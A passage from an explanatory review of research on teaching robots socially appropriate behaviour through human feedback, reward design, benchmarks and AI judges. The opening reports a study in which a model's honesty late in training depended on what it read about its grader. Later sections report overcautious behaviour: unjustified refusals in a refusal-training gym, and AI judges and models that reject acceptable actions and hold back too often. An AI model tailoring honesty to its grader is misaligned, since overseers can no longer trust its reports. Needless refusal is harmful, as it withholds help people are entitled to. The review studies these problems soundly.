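| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what the documents said about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in choices with no moral importance, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code, though the trend was weaker in some kinds of task.

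The experiments covered coding and some tests of honesty, so they don't show that an empathetic chatbot or robot would learn the same thing. But they suggest a problem with testing one. A robot that responds to the woman's needs will behave the same as one that responds to its judge's tastes, except when the judge is wrong, for example when it gives high scores for bringing people whatever they ask for.

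### A robot that can say no

Sometimes the considerate response is to refuse. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) introduces the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, a simulation that tests whether a robot can refuse dangerous commands without losing people's trust. At each step, the agent receives numbers describing the estimated risk of a command and the partner's personality, mood and trust. The simulation has no rooms or objects. The agent can comply, ask for clarification, propose an alternative, or refuse in one of four ways: plainly, with an explanation, with an empathetic explanation, or with an explanation and a safer suggestion.

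The reward is a hand-written formula. The agent gains points for progress on the task, for explaining itself and for refusing a command that is actually risky. It loses the most points for causing harm, and a small number for each refusal. It also loses points if the partner's trust falls too low or rises too high.

People contributed to the simulation, but nobody judged the trained agents. Kuzmenko and Shvai asked 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, to read ten short stories about dangerous requests. In one, a supervisor asks a robot to lift a crate that is too heavy for it. Participants' average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused with empathy and 6.20 when it refused and suggested something safer. These ratings helped set how the simulated partner's trust and mood change, and a target trust level of about 0.70 out of 1. Participants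 also rated how much they would blame the robot, but training didn't use those ratings.

Kuzmenko and Shvai trained agents with several versions of PPO. The table shows results first with the simulated personalities used in training, then with new personalities and altered conditions. Harm is the percentage of risky commands that the agent obeyed with harmful results.

| Agent | Harm (%) | Refusals per episode | Partner's trust |
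|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.7 → 9.9 | 14.2 → 27.9 | 0.94 → 0.46 |
| PPO with memory | 1.9 → 11.4 | 16.6 → 25.5 | 0.97 → 0.56 |
| PPO with unsafe actions blocked | 1.3 → 8.3 | 15.6 → 31.2 | 0.99 → 0.58 |
| PPO with a limit on violations | 1.5 → 8.9 | 16.9 → 30.1 | 0.97 → 0.46 |
| PPO without mood information | 3.1 → 12.0 | 9.5 → 18.0 | 0.88 → 0.29 |
| PPO without clarifying or proposing alternatives | 5.0 → 12.5 | 13.0 → 19.3 | 0.90 → 0.36 |

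Under familiar conditions, all the agents avoided most harm. The agent whose unsafe actions were blocked still caused harm on 1.3% of risky commands, and on 8.3% in the harder test, so the abstract's claim that blocking eliminates unsafe compliance is too strong. Removing the agent's ability to ask questions and propose alternatives tripled the harm under familiar conditions, so a robot evidently needs useful options besides obeying or refusing.

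The results support the idea that a reward can make an agent refuse when it should. But Kuzmenko and Shvai didn't test what happens without the points for justified refusals or train an agent by imitation for comparison. The tables also don't show how much of its tasks each agent completed, so the reward's effect on competence is unclear.

The trust scores are less convincing than the safety scores. Every agent in the table finished well above the target of 0.70 under familiar conditions, which by the benchmark's standard means the partner trusted it too much. One reason may be that the formula raises trust after any refusal with an explanation, even if the command was harmless. In a separate comparison, a PPO agent refused 19.2 times per episode. About four of those refusals (22%) were unjustified, yet the partner's trust was still 0.98.

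All ten stories involved a clearly dangerous request, so the ratings don't measure how people react to a needless refusal. People would probably trust a robot less if it refused harmless requests four times in an evening, even if it kindly explained why each time.

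## Can feedback capture what people find appropriate in a robot?

Feedback can capture some of it. People have taught real robots to show more fitting emotions and to gesture more naturally, using only yes-or-no answers or ratings out of five. Feedback is less informative when people give it only because somebody asked, and it can mislead when developers pool answers from people who want different things. Such differences are also a problem for instruction fine-tuning, because somebody has to decide which examples are good enough to copy.

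### One tutor and a toy robot

In *Making Human-Robot Interaction Emotionally Appropriate with Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Manaseryan and Kennington (2026) worked with Cozmo, a small toy-like robot that can move, make sounds and show facial expressions. Their model chose which of six groups of emotions Cozmo should display, such as joy and hope. They first trained it on 10,000 artificial dialogues, using supervised training and then GRPO. It chose the right emotion in 89.79% of artificial test dialogues, but on the real robot its choices often didn't fit the conversation.

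The training then continued live. One person, the tutor, talked to Cozmo for about nine hours over 18 sessions and gave yes-or-no feedback on 542 turns. GRPO used this feedback as the reward. The tutor approved of 66.7% of Cozmo's emotions in the first session and 94.9% in the last.

The tutor might have got used to Cozmo, so a blind test with ten new people is better evidence. Six of them agreed that the retrained robot's emotions matched its speech, while none said this of the earlier version. If live training had made no difference, six changed answers would all favour the same version only about 3% of the time. The average rating for consistency of personality rose from 3.70 to 4.50 out of 5. All ten people were comfortable with both versions.

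This is a small but encouraging result for human feedback. It doesn't show that rewards work better than examples, because both versions had already gone through supervised training and reinforcement learning. Learning from examples might even have been more efficient here. When the tutor said no, that ruled out one emotion and left five others. If the tutor had named the right emotion, each correction would have given the model a new example to copy.

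### Five rounds of gestures

Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, collected far more feedback, though from people who only watched videos. GPT-4.1 wrote code to move the joints of Pepper, a humanoid robot, as it spoke 50 short phrases of greeting, encouragement, apology, explanation and collaboration. In each of five rounds, a new group of 50 people rated the gestures from 1 to 5 for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity, and could add comments.

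The researchers used this feedback to train the model with DPO on pairs of gestures, treating the higher-rated gesture in each pair as the preferred response. They also put a summary of the ratings and comments into the model's prompt.

By the fifth round, all three ratings had improved significantly for every type of phrase. The relevance rating of the encouraging gestures rose from 2.00 to 2.78, but expressiveness rose by no more than 0.32 for any type of phrase. About half of the final ratings were above 3. Pepper spoke the same 50 phrases in every round, so the study doesn't show how well the improvement would carry over to new phrases.

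For this robot, most of the gain came from including people's feedback in the prompt rather than from training the model on their preferences. When Lee and colleagues removed the feedback from the prompt, the DPO-trained model used the same four or five gestures for everything, from greetings to apologies. The original model, given the feedback in its prompt but no extra training, produced gestures much like those of the full system, though less fluid.

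The prompt had its own problems. After people criticised the arm movements in the first round, the model largely stopped moving Pepper's arms.

### Asking for feedback or waiting for it

In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center screened 199 papers from 2020 to 2025 and kept 20 that used human feedback to train a robot and measured effects on both the robot and the people. They list ten as pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants and five as larger studies, none of which had participants representative of the robot's intended users. Only one of the 20 measured trust, and only one measured how safe people felt. The strict criteria and the use of a single database partly explain the small number of papers, but there is little evidence about how people experience robots trained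 this way.

The same researchers then tested whether the timing of feedback matters. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates in a workshop while a humanoid robot brought crates and took them away. They could give the robot a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for whether it kept enough distance from nearby people and robots. One group gave feedback whenever they liked, while the other had to give it after every third crate the robot delivered to a conveyor belt.

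| | Chose when to answer | Answered on request |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 21 |
| Answers per person | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Share of thumbs-up (%) | 78 | 93 |

Afterwards, everyone filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt. People who had felt less safe gave noticeably more thumbs-down if they chose when to give feedback, but this link was much weaker among those who gave it on request. The difference between the two groups is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The estimate is 1.0 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9.

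People who chose when to answer gave fewer answers but more complaints than those who were asked, roughly 1.2 per person compared with 0.6. The complaints matter because a reward model can't learn what people dislike from answers that are nearly all positive. Coroiu and colleagues suggest that the requests for feedback came at a bad moment, just after a successful delivery. They also note that the robots always stopped before colliding, so the distance was technically sufficient even when it felt too small. A household robot that asks "Was that helpful?" as it hands over a glass of water could get similarly flattering answers.

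Waiting for people to volunteer feedback also has a drawback, because some people give none. The researchers excluded four other people for this reason. If the tired woman on the sofa says nothing after the robot brings her water, she may be happy with it or too tired to complain. A robot that treats her silence as approval could learn to repeat something she disliked.

The experiment measured the quality of the feedback but didn't train a robot on it, so it is still unclear whether volunteered feedback produces a better robot, especially since there is less of it. The participants worked at the institute that ran the study, so they may not be typical.

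### Company or quiet

Even perfectly timed feedback can mislead a robot if it comes from people who disagree. In InterSocialBench, people chose a much wider range of actions than language models did. Xu and colleagues also asked people which actions they would find appropriate or inappropriate, and found that an action few people choose first can still be acceptable to most. In one scene, a robot with a low battery has to start a task in about 25 minutes. Of 17 people, 14 thought it appropriate for the robot to go and charge, and 12 thought it appropriate to keep somebody quiet company. But charging received 11 of the 16 valid first choices, and quiet company received only one.

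The researchers tested how well a single answer per scene could satisfy people, using the choice GPT-5.6 Sol made most often when playing 16 different personalities. This answer matched a person's first choice 41.0% of the time and was one that person had marked as inappropriate 11.7% of the time, compared with 10.3% and 37.3% for a random choice. The 41.0% is better than it looks, because even the most popular human answer to each scene matched people's first choices only 49.1% of the time.

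The models also held back more than people wanted. Quiet presence, staying nearby without starting an interaction, made up 15.4% of people's choices and between 17.9% and 32.6% of the models'. These figures may not apply to ordinary evenings at home, because the researchers wrote many of the scenes to include competing considerations. The questionnaire was in Chinese, and people elsewhere might choose differently.

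A single reward can hide a disagreement. Suppose ten people come home tired. Six want the robot to keep them company, and four want it to leave them alone. The table shows how much they would like each response, out of 10.

| Response | Six who want company | Four who want to be alone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them company | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Stay quietly nearby | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Leave them alone | 2 | 10 | 5.2 |

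Staying quietly nearby has the highest average, and nobody dislikes it. But pairwise choices don't record these numbers. Six of the ten people prefer company to either alternative, so the reward model scores company highest. If the robot starts out equally likely to give each response and the KL penalty β is 0.1, the optimal policy keeps people company 93% of the time, so the other four people nearly always get the response they like least.

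Instruction fine-tuning has the same problem if developers keep only the most popular answer as the reference. The robot learns to keep everybody company and scores 100% when tested against that reference. If they instead train it on all ten people's first choices, it copies the 60/40 split regardless of who is on the sofa, and people get their first choice only 52% of the time.

### Learning who wants what

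If a robot could identify which people wanted company, it could give everyone in the example their favourite response. A manufacturer could train a separate reward model for each person, but most people give too little feedback for this to work well. The manufacturer would also have to check the safety of every resulting policy.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a compromise called PREC, which sorts people into a few groups and trains one policy for each. PREC starts with a rough reward model for each group. It assigns each person to the group whose model best predicts their "good" and "bad" labels, then retrains each group's model, mainly on its members' labels, and repeats both steps.

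The researchers tested PREC on four simulated bodies that run or hop. Thirty artificial users each labelled 50 or 100 short recordings according to qualities such as speed and stability. With three or five groups, PREC produced policies that suited these users better than one shared policy or a separate policy for each user, both on average and for the least satisfied 30%. The advantage largely remained when the researchers changed up to 28% of the labels to imitate human mistakes.

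The artificial users had fixed preferences, which made them easier to group. The woman on the sofa might want company on Monday and quiet on Tuesday, so either group would be wrong for her on one of those days. The robot could ask her each evening, but the question might annoy her if she wants to be left alone.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information about real people helps a model predict what they want. Ten participants answered 78 questions on topics such as their personality, empathy and trust in robots. They then chose their preferred robot actions from five reasonable options in each of 1,800 scenes. Adding information from the questionnaire raised the average score of each of the 18 models by 2 to 17 points out of 100.

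Those gains are probably overstated, because the researchers reported whichever parts of the questionnaire worked best for each combination of person and model. Including all the answers sometimes worked less well. In a fairer test, an AI model reviewed the mistakes on 100 scenes and wrote lessons about how each person's traits affected their choices. These lessons raised the scores of five models on 850 other scenes by a further 1.4 to 8.9 points.

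Showing a model 20 of a person's earlier choices also helped. Like the feedback in Pepper's prompt, this changes the robot's behaviour without retraining. A household robot could therefore learn general good manners from many people and keep a record of what its own household likes.

### What the benchmarks count as appropriate

Many benchmarks remove disagreement before scoring. Each episode in LUDIUS, the simulated household described earlier, has one appropriate outcome by design. For *RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026), at least three annotators looked at each scene from a robot's point of view and judged whether possible actions were proper. The majority judgment decided the label, but experts reviewed actions with low agreement and could discard them. *RobotEQ-Video* (Che, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses short video clips and includes only actions on which annotators strongly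 agreed.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Who decides what is right | Best model's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUDIUS | Controls a simulated robot | The designers | 83.5 (GPT-6 Astra) | – |
| RobotEQ | Judges actions from an image | Most annotators | 73.9 (GPT-5.5) | 89.6 |
| RobotEQ-Video | Judges actions from a video | Annotators who strongly agree | 79.5 (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 86.9 |
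| RobotEQ 3.0 | Predicts one person's choices | That person | 74.8 (MiMo-VL-7B-RL) | – |

The four scores measure different things, so the table doesn't show which benchmark is hardest. The *RobotEQ* tests don't include the newest models. Removing disputed cases makes the scoring more reliable, but a high score then shows only that a model does well where people mostly agree. Such a test might leave out the choice between company and quiet.

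Current models handle stated wishes much better than unstated ones. In LUDIUS, the best models from six developers passed 87.4% of episodes that required remembering facts about a person, but only 66.1% of those that required working out what somebody knew or believed. They could also follow unfamiliar rules when told about them. One test reversed the household's customs, for example by having the robot serve children before their elders, and models that had passed under the original customs still passed in 56 of 57 cases. Every model had its lowest or nearly its lowest success rate when a request affected several people. The best result in those episodes was GPT-6 Astra's 77.0%.

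Fang and colleagues found a similar weakness. GPT-5.5 came close to people on politeness and privacy, but most models struggled with sensitivity to people's feelings. Written guidance on social norms helped weaker models but made almost no difference to GPT-5.5, whose score on the computer-generated images went from 72.4 to 72.2. In one scene, two visitors to a counselling robot have quarrelled and fallen silent. GPT-5.5 judged it improper to offer water or get tissues ready, while the annotators thought both were proper. Some counsellors might agree with GPT-5.5 and let the silence continue, so the annotators' label is debatable.

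None of these benchmarks provides a good comparison of training methods. Kim and colleagues tried only supervised training on LUDIUS. The closest comparison is between two versions of MiMo-VL-7B, a small open model, one from supervised training and the other from reinforcement learning. On *RobotEQ-Video*, the supervised version scored 73.8 and the reinforcement learning version 73.5 when they reasoned before answering. On *RobotEQ 3.0*, the reinforcement learning version scored higher, 65.6 to 61.9 without information about the person and 74.8 to 73.4 with it. Neither study explains what the reinforcement learning rewarded, so we can conclude little from these results about preference training for social behaviour.

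### Can an AI judge replace people?

AI judges are fairly reliable at rating empathy in text. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares how three experts, a group of crowdworkers and several language models rated 21 qualities of 200 conversations in which one person supported another. Median agreement, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts. Crowdworkers were less reliable than the models.

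The researchers compared the model with the median of three experts' ratings, which is steadier than one expert's rating and therefore easier to agree with. The result doesn't quite mean, then, that the model was as good as an expert. Experts agreed well about how much practical advice a reply gave (0.77), but poorly about whether it communicated an understanding of the person's experience (0.29). The model tended to have trouble with the same questions the experts disagreed on. A developer who wants a reliable reward should therefore ask about specific things a judge can observe, though these may leave out part of what makes a reply feel understanding.

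A later experiment supports the use of AI scores. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people practised comforting a simulated person, and some received advice from an AI coach. Coaching raised the empathy scores that an AI judge gave their replies. When other people picked the more empathetic of two conversations, they tended to choose the one the judge had scored higher.

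However, how a person feels about a reply depends on more than its words. The same paper cites evidence that people feel less heard when they learn that a reply came from an AI. A person talking to a robot will almost always be aware that it is a machine. A judge that reads only the text would miss this effect.

AI judges do worse when they have to assess physical actions. GPT-5.5 agreed with the annotators' majority about 75% of the time on *RobotEQ*'s real photographs, even after the researchers had removed many of the disputed actions. People agreed with the majority 87% of the time. Distorting the images to imitate a fisheye lens made most models do even worse.

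People also need to see what is happening to judge it well. Their judgements became less accurate when Che and colleagues showed them a single frame instead of a video, or only a description of the action. An AI judge that reads only text, like the one that labelled Chen and colleagues' training data, also lacks this visual information.

The direction of the mistakes matters more than their number. The table shows how some judges did on *RobotEQ-Video*'s computer-generated clips.

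| Judge | Appropriate actions accepted (%) | Inappropriate actions rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 87.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 74.0 | 85.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.3 | 87.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 99.3 | 17.7 |

GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 were about as good as people at rejecting bad actions, but they also rejected many good ones. A robot that learned from their judgements would probably hold back too often, which fits the models' preference for quiet presence in InterSocialBench. A robot that learned from LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B would learn that almost any action was acceptable. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of judgements, but a consistent bias doesn't, and training would build it into the robot's behaviour.

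In a trial with 400 videos, Che and colleagues found that AI judges were more accurate when they saw both the original video and an AI-generated clip of what might happen if the robot carried out the action. A developer could also have people label a few hundred of the robot's own actions before training, then check separately how often the AI judge accepts bad actions and how often it rejects good ones. A single accuracy figure would not show whether the judge's errors make the robot intrusive or withdrawn.
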